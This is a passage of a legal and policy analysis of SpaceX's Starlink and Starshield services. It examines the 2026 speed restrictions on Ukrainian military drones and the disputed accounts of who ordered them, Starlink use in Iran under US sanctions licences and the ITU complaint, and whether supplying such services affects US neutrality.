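Ukrainian officials criticized Musk for the consequences. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Zelenskyy, wrote that "civilians, children are being killed" because Starlink had not been available, and he blamed Musk's ignorance and big ego (Pringle, 2023). Lukashevych told Shuster that Musk had "saved the Russian fleet."

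Other critics object to Musk having the choice at all. Martha Lane Fox, a member of Britain's House of Lords, said Musk's sole control of Starlink allowed "his whims to dictate access to vital infrastructure". Stein wants governments to keep strong control over who has access to such technology. Fitzgerald and Thompson worry instead that a company helping one side on its own initiative could draw the United States into the war, and they want the government to review such help before it starts.

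Musk's case is strongest on Crimea, if his account is true. A company that donates a civilian service has not obviously agreed to extend it overnight for an attack on a nuclear power's fleet, and Musk said he would have followed an order from the US president to do so. These arguments are much weaker for the Kherson shutdown, if it happened as Reuters reported, because troops in combat were already depending on the coverage.

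SpaceX's claim that Starlink is a civilian service has also become harder to sustain. By 2026 the Pentagon was SpaceX's customer, and the company was restoring network access to Ukrainian attack drones by name. Critics object that Musk was free to choose either way, even when he chose well, and few of them dispute that the registration list helped Ukraine. Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Ukrainian officials were again accusing SpaceX of slowing their drones.

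## The restrictions on Ukraine's military service in October and November 2026

On the night of 13–14 October 2026, Ukrainian military drones that relied on Starshield began losing their connection in flight. SpaceX had given no warning. Over the next seven weeks, Musk and senior members of the US government gave contradictory accounts of the decision to restrict service. By 2 December, neither Ukraine nor Congress had found out who made it.

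### The October slowdown

The connection failed when a drone flew too fast. By 15 October Ukraine's defence ministry said terminals worked again at up to 160 kilometres per hour, although some cut out at 110 to 120, according to h.ua's Ukrainian news summary *Білий дім наказав Пентагону обмежити Starshield для ЗСУ* (2026). On 19 October Zelenskyy said equipment was failing at speeds between 130 and 161 kilometres per hour, depending on the part of the front, according to h.ua's *Обмеження швидкості Starshield порушило роботу українських дронів та зв'язку на фронті* (2026).

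A speed limit like this especially harms air defence. Ukraine uses interceptor drones against the Shahed, a Russian attack drone, and an interceptor held to 160 kilometres per hour struggles to catch the newer jet-powered version. Cook (2026) explains in *Europe and US on collision course over Starshield* that the limit also makes Ukraine's strike drones too slow to reach their targets before Russian forces can shoot them down. Crews abandoned several missions on the first night.

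Nobody knows how many people died as a result. The day after the connections began to fail, a Russian strike on a shopping centre in the western city of Lutsk killed six people, according to tv3.lt's *Ukraina priversta ieškoti išeities*, a Lithuanian summary of a Defense One article. It is unclear whether unrestricted interceptors would have stopped that attack.

In a letter published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026), two Democratic senators, Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons, wrote that Russia launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks during the disruption. Their figure seems to come from a count of 1,600 bombs and 2,300 drones in one week. It does not measure how many got through because of the speed limit.

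On 24 October Ukrainian officials reported that the service was working again. US officials also said it was back to normal, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026).

### New limits in November

On 12 November Zelenskyy reported new disruptions along more than 700 miles of the front and over Russian-held areas. He called them "systematic speed restrictions", not random errors. SpaceX told Axios that this was "false" and that it had not changed Ukraine's access. *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that, according to Ukrainian officials, SpaceX told them there was a technical issue. The two answers are consistent only if SpaceX meant that a fault had slowed the drones without anyone deciding to restrict them.

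That became harder to believe later in the month. In an interview the BBC published on 26 November, Zelenskyy confirmed that restrictions remained over Russian-occupied territory, although speeds had recovered over Ukrainian-held land. Two unnamed Ukrainian military sources said the same in the Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*. A technical fault would be unlikely to stop at the front line, so the pattern suggests a deliberate geofence, but it does not show who chose the boundary.

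One of the military sources said the limits had caused very heavy losses of medium-range strike drones and forced Ukraine to cancel some missions. These drones include the FP-2, which can carry 200 kilograms and fly up to 700 kilometres. According to UA.News' *Disruptions to Starshield's operations could make it harder to repel the Russian*, the Institute for the Study of War warned that further disruption could make it harder for Ukraine to contain Russia's offensive and to counterattack.

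On 2 December Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said that Starlink was working as it should and allowing Ukraine to defend itself. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said the same day that speed limits remained, according to *Марко Рубіо пояснив, чому Starshield досі не працює в Україні*. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because the limits affect defence as well as attacks over occupied land. Zelenskyy said that interceptors could not catch jet-powered Shaheds over occupied territory, and that it was often too late once the Shaheds had reached Ukrainian-held territory, according to Voice of America's *Рубіо*.

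### The competing accounts

The October slowdown came during a quarrel over Ukraine's attacks on Russian refineries, which Trump blamed for high diesel prices before the midterm elections. On 10 October he said Zelenskyy had "better damn well stop", and Musk responded on X that "Zelensky has gone too far." *Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Hindustan Times, includes these remarks. They suggest a motive for both men, so they do not help much in deciding whose motive was behind the slowdown.

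The Journal's unnamed sources said that Musk ordered the slowdown. Writing for Reuters, Banco and Slattery (2026), in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, reported the opposite, also from unnamed sources. The main versions are:

| Date in 2026 | Who gave it | Version | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October | Musk | The US military and ultimately the president decide any limits | On the record, in a post on X |
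| 16 October | Reuters | The White House directed the Pentagon to restrict Starshield | Anonymous: two US officials and one Western official |
| 16 October | Trump | "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon" | On the record |
| 20 October | Hegseth | The government issued no directive, and SpaceX can make decisions under its terms of service | On the record |
| About 20 October | Wall Street Journal | Musk ordered the speed cap | Anonymous: US officials and people familiar with the matter |
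| 21 October | Rubio | Access to Starlink is a decision for SpaceX | On the record |
| 24–25 October | Musk | SpaceX limited commercial Starlink because Ukraine broke its terms, but the government controls Starshield | On the record |
| November | SpaceX | Ukraine's access had not changed | On the record, in a statement to Axios |
| November | SpaceX | There was a technical issue | Second-hand, from Ukrainian officials |

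SpaceX's staff presumably made the change, so the dispute is about whether anyone in the government told them to.

Reuters's account could be true despite Trump's denial. According to h.ua, a senior US official told Reuters that the president had never made such a request, but the White House did not answer when asked whether another official might have.

Some of the Journal's sources said Musk acted unilaterally, which is harder to reconcile with the Reuters report. But another said he had spoken to several senior officials, including Trump, before imposing the cap. Both reports could be true if somebody at the White House asked for the cap and Musk then ordered his staff to impose it.

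The Journal also reported that SpaceX representatives called the White House during the uproar, hoping to agree to say that the two sides had coordinated beforehand. SpaceX would have had little need to do this if it had a written directive, but it might have if it had acted on a spoken request. Both sides had reasons to shift the blame, so the anonymous accounts warrant some caution.

Part of the confusion comes from the name Starshield. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wrote to Musk that the US government buys the service in Ukraine under a contract, while SpaceX is developing separate systems that the government will own (Himes, 2026). Musk's claim that the government owns and controls "Starshield systems" fits those separate systems much better than the service in Ukraine.

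The same distinction may explain Rubio's statements. On 17 October he said Ukraine's terminals did not have access to Starshield, and on 2 December he said the Starshield contracts were not yet in force. If he meant the separate systems, both statements could be true, but they would not address Ukraine's complaint. According to *Falschaussage bei Interview*, an article by the German outlet news.de, Pentagon contracts had given Ukraine access to Starshield since 2024.

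Musk's explanation about the terms of service has problems too. He said Ukraine had used commercial Starlink for offensive drone strikes, but Ukrainian officials denied that this violated the terms. SpaceX had tolerated such strikes over occupied Ukraine for months, and the cap also stopped interceptors. The dispute may have been partly about price. UA.News' *Monopol kosmiczny i wpływ polityczny* cites a Washington Post report that Musk complained that American forces had flown combat drones on a cheaper Starshield plan meant for use on the ground. If Ukraine's drones were on a similar plan, a speed cap might have been a way to enforce it, but there is no public evidence that they were.

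### Requests for an explanation

On 15 October, four Republican and five Democratic senators asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether any US official had "directed, authorized, approved, or had advance knowledge of" the changes, according to the Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine* (2026).

The inspector general, Platte Moring, first suggested that the senators ask the under secretary for policy. The under secretary's office replied that the disruptions were a contractual matter for the Air Force and the Space Force, which manage the SpaceX contract. Moring gave the senators the same answer on 27 October. His spokeswoman said his office might reconsider if new information emerged. Moring made no finding about who gave the order, so his refusal does not support either side's account.

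Other members of Congress appealed directly to SpaceX and the White House. Four senators asked SpaceX for records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Senators Seek SpaceX Records on Reported Ukraine Satellite Limits* (2026). On 20 October, Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican, called for an investigation and argued that Musk could have broken the law if he acted alone, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk on Who Ordered Ukraine Starshield Slowdown* (2026). On 23 October, House members from Silicon Valley demanded a government-wide investigation in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They wrote that either a private contractor had made "life-and-death national security decisions" or Trump had restricted an ally's military communications.

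Shaheen and Coons made the most detailed request on 13 November. They asked SpaceX to preserve its contracts, network logs, software instructions and communications with the White House and the Pentagon, and to answer their questions by 30 November. These are the right records to ask for because they could show who changed the setting and why. By 2 December there was no public sign that SpaceX had replied.

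Himes wrote to Musk a week later, after his staff asked for a briefing several times and got no substantive response. He argued that SpaceX's use of its commercial satellites did not entitle it to change the government's service unilaterally. He also warned that he would find it difficult to keep supporting funding for the separate government-owned systems until he had satisfactory answers. In a second letter, to the director of national intelligence, he wrote that his committee could not fund systems "that the government will not fully control", according to the Kyiv Independent's *Incoming Democratic chairman warns US lawmakers could halt SpaceX funding* (2026).

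Himes was still waiting on 29 November, when he told CNN that SpaceX had to answer for its conduct, according to Ya Libnan's *SpaceX denies Iran used Starlink against U.S. forces* (2026). His position should strengthen in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress and he is due to become the committee's chairman. The committee could then issue subpoenas, which would be harder for SpaceX to ignore than letters.

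The Ukrainian Congress Committee of America, the Ukrainian American Bar Association and a group called Frequency Forward petitioned the FCC to stop SpaceX acquiring radio spectrum for a mobile phone service, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian organizations in the US ask communications regulator to reject SpaceX's spectrum*. Their lawyer, Arthur Belendyuk, argued that Musk had misled the public about his role in the restrictions and that his conduct was contrary to the public interest. The petition includes a statement by Serhii Matviiuk, who says Russian drones killed his wife when they destroyed a grocery store in Lutsk while the restrictions were weakening air defence.

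The petitioners asked the FCC at least to wait for Congress to finish its investigations. This request is more realistic than asking the FCC to reject the deal, which would require it to decide a disputed question of fact first.

On 24 November Denys Sienik, Ukraine's senior diplomat in Washington, wrote that none of the key parties had been able to clarify who made the decision, according to TASR's *Ukrajina*. A senior NATO official said on 1 December that the alliance could not determine who made it either, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *NATO confused about what is going on with Starshield in Ukraine* (2026).

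### Attribution under each account

Under the general rules of state responsibility, whether the speed cap was an act of the United States depends on which account is true. If the Reuters account is correct, the cap was a US act because SpaceX was acting on officials' instructions.

The denial on Trump's behalf could be true without helping the United States. Even if he made no request himself, a request by another official acting in an official capacity would count as an act of the state, even if that official exceeded his authority.

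If Musk acted alone, the cap was not an act of the United States under these rules, even though SpaceX had a contract with the government. If Himes is correct that SpaceX had no right to change the service, Musk was disregarding the government's instructions. Hegseth's version leads to the same result, because a company that enforces its own terms of service is making its own decision.

The case is hardest to judge if Musk discussed the cap with Trump beforehand, because whether Trump instructed him could depend on a few words in a phone call. If Trump asked for the cap, that would probably count as an instruction, even if Musk was eager to comply. If Musk announced his plan and Trump merely didn't object, the decision was still Musk's.

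The United States could also have made the cap its own act afterwards by clearly adopting it. The joint message that SpaceX reportedly wanted might have come close to doing so. Instead, Trump denied responsibility and told reporters on 19 October that he "would like to find out" who was behind the cap. According to the Associated Press, Vice President JD Vance hinted at coordination with Musk, but a hint is not clear enough to count as adoption.

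Ukraine would have to prove its version, although Americans hold the records. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice allowed a state in that position to rely on circumstantial evidence, as long as it left no room for reasonable doubt. The public evidence about the speed cap falls well short of that standard.

On the traditional reading of Article VI, the cap was attributable to the United States whether Musk or the White House ordered it, provided that limiting a terminal's service is an activity in outer space, which seems probable. The distinction between Starlink and Starshield would not matter either, because both services used the same satellites. On the narrow reading, Ukraine would have to prove who gave the order. On the due diligence reading, it would have to show that the United States had not taken reasonable care to keep SpaceX within the treaty's rules.

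### Did the United States owe Ukraine a duty?

Even if the cap was an act of the United States, Ukraine has a claim only if the cap breached an international obligation. A breach of SpaceX's contract would not be enough, because breaching a commercial contract does not in itself breach international law. Himes also describes the contract as one between SpaceX and the US government, so if SpaceX broke it, the government would be the one with a complaint.

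A promise from one government to the other would be a better basis. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia undertook not to use economic coercion to subordinate Ukraine's sovereign rights to their own interests. If an American official slowed the drones to stop attacks on refineries, Ukraine could argue this was such coercion. But American officials have treated the memorandum as a political commitment rather than a binding treaty, and it is debatable whether limiting a military service that the United States pays for is economic coercion.

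Ukraine might also rely on the customary rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. How Ukraine conducts a lawful defence is arguably such a matter. But the *Nicaragua* case is a serious obstacle. The United States had stopped its economic aid to Nicaragua, cut sugar imports from there by 90 percent and then imposed a trade embargo. The International Court of Justice did not regard these measures as a breach of the rule. If a state may withdraw aid and trade to put pressure on another government, it can probably also limit a communications service it provides voluntarily.

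In the same judgment, the Court held that the embargo did breach a treaty of friendship between the United States and Nicaragua. A binding agreement that guaranteed the service or required notice before any restriction would likewise make Ukraine's position much stronger, but none of the officials who complained publicly about the cap seems to have cited one.

Zelenskyy said the restrictions were "helping the Russians kill more Ukrainians". A state can be responsible for knowingly assisting another state's wrongful act, and Russia's invasion is plainly wrongful. However, limiting help to the victim does not normally count as assisting the attacker. According to the International Law Commission, the assisting state must also intend to facilitate the wrongful act. Using the restrictions to pressure Ukraine over refineries would suggest a different intention, although they could harm Ukrainian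 civilians just as much.

The closest thing to a specific rule on limiting service is Article 35 of the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency. It allows a member state to suspend all or only some kinds of international telecommunication services if it immediately notifies the other members. If an American official ordered the cap, Ukraine could complain that it learned of the cap only when its drones failed. The United States could reply that Article 48 preserves states' freedom over their military radio installations. Even if Ukraine won the argument, the United States would have breached only its duty to notify.

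Ukraine might also base a claim on two other duties in the Outer Space Treaty. Article IX requires due regard for other states' corresponding interests in space, but reading a right to fast service into it would be a stretch. Article VI requires states to exercise continuing supervision over their companies' space activities, and Ukraine could invoke this duty without proving who gave the order. The US government licensed the satellites and paid for the service, yet its president said he did not know who had slowed it. If that was true, American supervision of the network was loose. It may still not have breached Article VI, because the treaty does not specify how closely a state must supervise a company. Supervision is also meant to keep the company's activities within the treaty, which the speed cap does not appear to have violated.

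## Starlink in Iran: a US sanctions licence and a complaint to the UN telecommunications agency

Iran objects to SpaceX providing Starlink on its territory at all, whereas Ukraine's complaint is that SpaceX sometimes withholds it. The Iranian government never licensed the network, and since 2023 it has been asking the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) to have the terminals in Iran switched off. Unlike Ukraine, Iran can cite a specific international rule about the service.

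### The activation of September 2022

Mahsa Amini died in custody in September 2022 after Iran's morality police arrested her over her hijab. Protests followed, and the government tried to cut off internet access for most of Iran's 80 million people, according to the law firm Willkie (2022). On 23 September the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers sanctions, issued General License D-2 so that technology companies could do more to help Iranians communicate. Musk announced the same day that he was activating Starlink.

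Starlink satellites already passed over Iran, so "activating" the service mainly meant letting terminals there connect. But the country had few dishes, so the announcement probably did little for most Iranians that autumn.

### What the licence allowed

American sanctions forbid US companies to supply most goods and services to Iran. OFAC's *General License D-2* allowed companies to offer Iranians messaging, social media, video calls and the cloud services that support them, as well as "non-commercial-grade Internet connectivity services" and satellite capacity for communications. Because it was a general licence, any company that met its terms could rely on it without applying.

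A separate hardware list included "residential consumer" satellite terminals and their antennas and receivers, if they fell into certain less sensitive categories of American export control. "Consumer" meant that the public could buy the product without restriction and install it without much help from the supplier. Travellers leaving the United States could take authorized hardware to Iran in their luggage.

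The licence excluded commercial-grade connections, such as dedicated satellite links with guaranteed quality, and any equipment or connections that the supplier knew, or had reason to know, were meant for the Iranian government. Companies could apply to OFAC for a specific licence to go beyond these terms, and OFAC would consider applications case by case.

D-2 does not mention Starlink. A household dish with an ordinary subscription looks much like what the licence describes, but whether it qualified depended on the dish's export classification and on where "commercial-grade" service begins. SpaceX had to either judge for itself whether D-2 applied or apply for a specific licence.

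The change for satellite internet was also smaller than the publicity suggested. An earlier version of the licence already allowed consumer-grade satellite connections for personal communications, according to JD Supra. On 17 May 2024 OFAC made the terms permanent by moving them, with some amendments, into its Iran regulations (OFAC, 2024).

Musk said sanctions had stopped him from serving Crimea. For Iran, the US government removed at least part of that obstacle with a sanctions licence, D-2. The licence did not require SpaceX to serve anyone, and it could not give permission on Iran's behalf, so a dish that was legal to supply under US law could still be illegal to use in Iran.

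### How terminals reached Iran

Iran told the ITU that people had imported the terminals illegally and were using them on subscriptions registered to addresses abroad. Russian units got Starlink in much the same way, but the US government helped get some of the terminals into Iran.

In October 2026 a former US official told Reuters that the Biden administration had asked SpaceX to turn on Starlink in Iran during the 2022 protests. The official said the administration had also helped move terminals into the country, but would not say how many. Several other officials described the request, but only this one, who was anonymous, described the terminals. The fullest copy of the report is NDTV's *US Asked Musk For Years To Alter Starlink Service In Ukraine*, which also describes requests concerning Yemen and Lebanon.

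NetFreedom Pioneers, an American non-profit, received US grants for more than two years to get Starlink kits into Iran, according to *Activists sound alarm over US cuts to programs providing internet access* (Atwood, Hansler and Lyngaas, 2025). The grants were small, about $150,000 in 2024, and stopped in January 2025, when Rubio paused foreign assistance.

That June, Israel attacked Iran, and Iran shut down the internet. Days after the attacks began, NetFreedom Pioneers asked the State Department to urgently restore its grant, but more than a week later the department had not done so. Musk answered a public appeal to provide Starlink to the Iranian people with "The beams are on." In the opinion piece *Elon Musk, Trump’s private citizen war lord?*, Nesbit gives an estimate of roughly 20,000 active terminals, all bought on the black market, and calls Musk's decision unilateral.

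Musk may not have made the decision entirely on his own. Reuters's sources said the Trump administration discussed with Musk and SpaceX how to get terminals into Iran and activate them after the strikes of June 2025. They gave no exact dates, so it is unclear whether Musk or the government acted first.

The US government supplied terminals itself the following winter. The Independent's *Trump administration ‘smuggled Starlink terminals into Iran’ amid brutal crackdown* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the State Department had bought nearly 7,000 terminals and that the United States had smuggled about 6,000 of them into Iran. Officials diverted money from other internet-freedom projects to do it. Trump reportedly knew about the deliveries, but it was unclear whether he had approved them.

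The Independent describes this as the first time the United States had sent Starlink directly to Iran. That fits the account of 2022 only if the Biden administration helped without sending the terminals itself.

### The blackout and war of 2026

The terminals arrived during a crackdown on protests that had begun in late December 2025. In January 2026 Iran shut off the internet almost completely for more than two weeks, and Starlink was one of the few ways to get information out. By mid-February HRANA, a US-based human rights group, estimated that 7,002 protesters had died.

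Iranian authorities reportedly jammed Starlink's signals, causing heavy data loss, and security forces seized terminals in raids, according to *What Iran’s Starlink Shutdown and Ukraine’s Drone War Reveal*. Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, secretary of Iran's Supreme Council of Cyberspace, later claimed that Iran had disrupted about 80% of Starlink's data packets in the country during the December unrest, according to Tehran Times' *Iran develops countermeasures against Starlink*. He had an obvious reason to exaggerate, since the claim might discourage people from buying terminals.

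Musk reportedly waived the Starlink subscription fee for users in Iran that January, but Iranians caught with a terminal still risk years in prison.

The United States and Israel struck Iran again in February 2026, and the Trump administration again talked with SpaceX about how to get terminals into the country and switch them on. Neither the administration nor SpaceX has publicly confirmed that those terminals worked.

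In late November the Washington Post reported that Iran had used Starlink in attacks on US forces. SpaceX said it had no evidence of this "either internally or from the Pentagon", according to Reuters' *SpaceX says report Iran used Starlink to attack US forces* (2026). CBS News' *Iran hints at use of Starlink in war after SpaceX denies it* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied the claim, saying Tehran would decide how to use the "spoils of war", and that Trump called it possible.

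If Iranian forces did use captured terminals, the smuggling helped them as well as the people it was meant to help. SpaceX could not have relied on D-2 as a defence if it had knowingly served those forces, because the licence excluded services meant for the Iranian government.

### The complaint to the Radio Regulations Board

The ITU's Radio Regulations, a treaty on the use of radio frequencies, prohibit private companies and individuals from operating a transmitter, such as a Starlink dish, without a licence from the government "to which the station in question is subject". Resolution 22, which ITU member states adopted at a radio conference in 2019 and later revised, applies this principle to satellite networks, so a dish may transmit from a country only if that country has authorized it.

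The resolution also requires the notifying administration, the government that registers a network's frequencies with the ITU, to limit unauthorized use "to the extent practicable". If another government reports unlicensed dishes, the notifying administration must cooperate as far as possible to resolve the problem, and the reporting government must do what it can to stop the transmissions.

Norway was the notifying administration for the Starlink filings at issue, and the United States was listed as an associated administration. Iran complained to the Radio Regulations Board, which considers disputes over these rules. The main decisions are in ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services in the territory of the Islamic Republic* and, for the last meeting in the table, ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026).

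| Meeting | Date | What the Board decided |
|---|---|---|
| 92nd | March 2023 | Reminded Norway of its obligations and asked Iran for details |
| 94th | October 2023 | Asked Norway and the United States to disable the terminals in Iran immediately |
| 95th | March 2024 | Urged both to act and questioned their claim that checking locations was impracticable |
| 96th | June 2024 | Strongly urged both to disable the terminals as SpaceX had done in other countries |
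| 97th | Late 2024 | Told both that restrictions in customer contracts did not amount to compliance |
| 98th | Early 2025 | Concluded that there was evidence of unauthorized transmissions and urged Norway to stop them |
| 99th | Mid-2025 | Found an implied duty to use any means available, including remote deactivation |
| 100th | November 2025 | Rejected the argument that Iran had to locate every terminal first |
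| 101st | March 2026 | Found that Norway had not complied, but said it had no power to suspend the frequencies |
| 102nd | June–July 2026 | Repeated its requests after neither government replied |

### The American and Norwegian replies

Norway missed the Board's second meeting on the case without replying. Norway and the United States later argued that SpaceX did not sell or activate terminals in Iran and that customers' contracts did not allow them to be used there. SpaceX had disabled the terminals that Iran identified, but the US government said it was not practicable to verify the location of every terminal. Peter de Selding reports in *US, Norway duck issue of illicit Starlink use in Iran* that the two regulators also suggested the Iranian government might be the one using the service. Iran had in fact connected a terminal to gather evidence for its complaint.

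The argument about practicability is weak. Terminals report their positions to SpaceX, and the Board took a warning shown to users in Iran, in English and Persian, as a sign that the network was checking their location. According to Kratos, Iran pointed out that SpaceX had switched off service in South Africa. By November 2025 the Board had also noted that SpaceX had found and disabled more than 2,500 terminals operating illegally in another area. A few months later, SpaceX restricted service across Ukraine to a list of approved terminals.

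The US assurances to the Board are also hard to reconcile with what the former official told Reuters. In 2024 the Board recorded assurances that nobody had activated terminals in Iran. If the former official is right, the White House had asked SpaceX to turn on the service there in 2022. The regulators may have meant only that customers could not open an account from an Iranian address, but the Board was asking about terminals that people were using.

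The two governments had a better legal argument in the text of Resolution 22, which does not explicitly require an operator to disable terminals remotely. Norway refused to make SpaceX do so without an explicit requirement, and the Board accepted that the duty was only implied. Still, a duty to cooperate "to the maximum extent" would mean very little if a government did not have to ask its operator to stop transmissions that the operator was able to stop.

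The Board also noted repeatedly that Iran had not explained what it had done to find the terminals, and told Iran to keep looking. But the Board held that Norway's duty did not depend on Iran finding them.

There is no sign that SpaceX complied, except for the individual terminals that Iran identified. In March 2026 the United States told the Board that it was exceeding its mandate. Iran asked for Starlink's frequencies to be suspended, which might have put real pressure on SpaceX, but the Board said it had no authority to suspend them. It could publish the case on a web page, which Norway and the United States had objected to, and raise it at the next world radio conference, in 2027. In *On Starlink in Iran & Russia jamming of European satellites* (January 2025), de Selding took the dispute as a reason to doubt that the ITU could regulate collisions and debris.

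Iran's foreign ministry then summoned the Norwegian ambassador on 4 October 2026 and gave him a protest note, according to Tehran Times' *Reuters*.

### Who answers for the service in Iran?

The radio rules make a different state answerable than the Outer Space Treaty does. SpaceX is American, and the United States registers its satellites, but Norway had notified the frequencies. In November 2025 the Board concluded that an associated administration, the United States' role in the case, has no obligations under the Radio Regulations. For a time, this left Norway as the only state in the case. Four months later the Board noted that the United States had also notified frequencies that support Starlink, and it resumed its requests to both countries.

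Norway and the United States both told the Board that their licences limited Starlink to places where it had authorization. If so, Norway had some legal power over SpaceX, even though SpaceX is not a Norwegian company, and chose not to use it.

The radio rules contain an obligation that was plausibly breached in Iran's case, whereas it was hard to find one that SpaceX's refusals of service in Ukraine had breached. The rules also place duties directly on governments, so Iran does not have to attribute SpaceX's conduct to the United States to claim that the United States failed to act. Iran's main legal difficulty is that the Board is not a court, and the United States disputes both the Board's reading of Resolution 22 and its authority.

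If Iran wanted to attribute the service itself to the United States, Article VI would help on the traditional reading, because providing Starlink in Iran would be an American national activity. Article III would require that activity to comply with international law, including the radio rules. On the narrow reading, Iran would have to rely on the reported requests from the White House. A request that SpaceX carried out could count as an instruction under the ordinary rules, but a sanctions licence alone would not, because it only permits a company to act.

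The US government itself bought the smuggled terminals and sent them to Iran, so no special rule is needed to attribute that conduct to the United States. Iran would still have to identify a breach of international law, and breaking an Iranian customs rule would not be enough. It might argue that supplying transmitters for unlicensed use defeated the purpose of the radio rules, or that giving a protest movement communications equipment was unlawful intervention. For the second argument, Iran would have to show coercion, which is difficult when the equipment mainly let people talk to each other.

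Iran also raised the matter outside the ITU, telling a UN meeting in Vienna in February 2026 that the unlicensed service violated its sovereignty. Russia argued there that Starlink might breach the Outer Space Treaty's requirement to consider other states' interests, according to Minval Politika's *Иран и Россия посчитали деятельность Starlink незаконной*. The Russian army had been using smuggled terminals until SpaceX cut them off that month.

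### Free expression and sovereignty

The case for the service is that Iran shuts down the internet when its people most need it. Evan Firoozi, who runs NetFreedom Pioneers, told CNN that millions of people depend on Starlink and similar tools for uncensored information. Iran is a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the freedom to seek and receive information "regardless of frontiers". Governments may restrict that freedom only where necessary for aims such as national security. A nationwide blackout is very hard to justify on those terms, especially one that hides the killing of protesters.

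This does not show that SpaceX may ignore the licensing rule. The Covenant gives people rights against their governments, but it does not clearly entitle a foreign company to operate transmitters in their country. The United States could have argued that it was entitled to disregard the radio rules in response to Iran's human rights abuses, although lawyers disagree about when a state that is not the victim may do that. In the replies the Board summarized, the United States instead argued about practicability, evidence and the Board's powers.

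Iran argues that every state decides who may transmit from its territory, and that Starlink is a security threat. In its protest to Norway, Iran accused the United States and Israel of using Starlink for interventionist activities against it. The accusation is self-serving, but given the reports of smuggled terminals and White House requests, it is not absurd for Iran to see the network as partly an instrument of American policy.

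Iranian officials have also said they want SpaceX to apply for a licence so that Iranians can use the service legally, according to Mehr News Agency. An Iranian licence would probably require SpaceX to censor content or disconnect users during protests, which would defeat many people's purpose in buying a dish.

The sovereignty argument is stronger as a general rule than as a defence of Iran's conduct. If a government could authorize its companies to serve any country whose censorship it disliked, China or Russia could claim the same right over their rivals' territory. The United States would probably not accept thousands of unlicensed foreign terminals on its soil because another government thought Americans needed better information. Iran therefore has the better case on the radio rules alone, even though SpaceX's compliance would have helped the Iranian government silence its own people.

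## Whether Starlink makes the United States a party to the war

Russia objects to Starlink because it helps Ukraine fight. Russia could be claiming that the United States has broken its duties as a neutral state, that it has joined the war, or that Russia may lawfully attack the satellites. People often treat these claims as one, but the law has a separate test for each.

### What a neutral state has to do

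A neutral state stays out of a war between other states, called belligerents, and they must keep their forces off its territory. The main rules for war on land are in Hague Convention V, which appears on the Red Cross's treaty database as the ICRC's *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1907). Three of its articles matter for Starlink:

- **Article 7:** A neutral state need not stop private exports of weapons, or of anything else an army can use.
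- **Article 8:** It need not stop belligerents from using cables or "wireless telegraphy apparatus", whether the equipment belongs to the state or to private owners.
- **Article 9:** If it restricts any of this, it must treat both sides alike, and it must see that private owners of communications equipment do the same.

The convention applies only if every belligerent is a party to it. The United States ratified it in 1909, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Convention respecting the rights and duties of neutral powers and persons* (1907). Ukraine declared in 2015 that the Hague Conventions bound it as a successor to the Soviet Union, according to Verdragenbank's *Protocol on the accession to the Convention for the pacific settlement*. The International Court of Justice has treated neutrality as a principle of customary law that applies in every war between states.

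A neutral government may not supply war material itself. Under the traditional rules, an American company could sell rifles to a belligerent, but the US Army could not give them away.

### Does Article VI remove the protection?

Gutzman (2017) argues in *State Responsibility for Non-State Actors in Times of War* that Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty removes this distinction between companies and governments in space. A company's sales do not normally affect its home state's neutrality, because they are not acts of the state. On the traditional reading of Article VI, however, a company's space services are acts of its home state, so if the company provides a belligerent with military communications or satellite images, the state is providing them too.

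His main example is DigitalGlobe, an American imaging company that had more than 40 governments as customers. If one of them started a war and kept receiving pictures of its enemy's border, the enemy might conclude that the United States had chosen to help, even if no American official knew what the contract covered.

Timothy Goines, Jeff Biller and Jeremy Grunert raised the same problem for Starlink in *The Russia-Ukraine War and the Space Domain*, published in March 2022 by the Lieber Institute. The institute studies the law of war at West Point, the US military academy. They thought Article VI might override the exemption for private exports in Article 7.

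The argument looks weaker when the dishes and the connection are considered separately. Selling a dish is an export and probably not an activity in outer space, so Article VI does not affect it. The connection is a communications service, which makes Article 8 relevant. Tara Brown, a military professor at the US Naval War College, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Risk of Commercial Actors in Outer Space* (2022) that Article 8 covers modern networks as well as the telegraph. If she is right, it does not matter whether Article VI makes Starlink the government's own network, because Article 8 also covers equipment that belongs to the state.

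Satellite images are a harder case, because Article 8 covers only communications. In August 2022 a charity bought the Ukrainian government exclusive use of a radar satellite run by a Finnish company. On Gutzman's argument, Finland was then supplying Ukraine with military intelligence. A plausible but not conclusive reply is that Article VI was never meant to change the law of neutrality. Nothing in the thin drafting record suggests that it was, but Article III of the treaty requires states to follow international law in space, which includes the law of neutrality.

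Gutzman is uncomfortable with the result of his own reading, writing that "States should not be dragged into war on a technicality". He proposes that a state should lose its neutrality only if it affirmatively approves the company's service after war breaks out. He bases this on Article 103 of the UN Charter, under which Charter obligations prevail over those in other treaties. That basis is weak because Article VI does not oblige anyone to treat a state as a belligerent, so there is no conflict of obligations for Article 103 to resolve.

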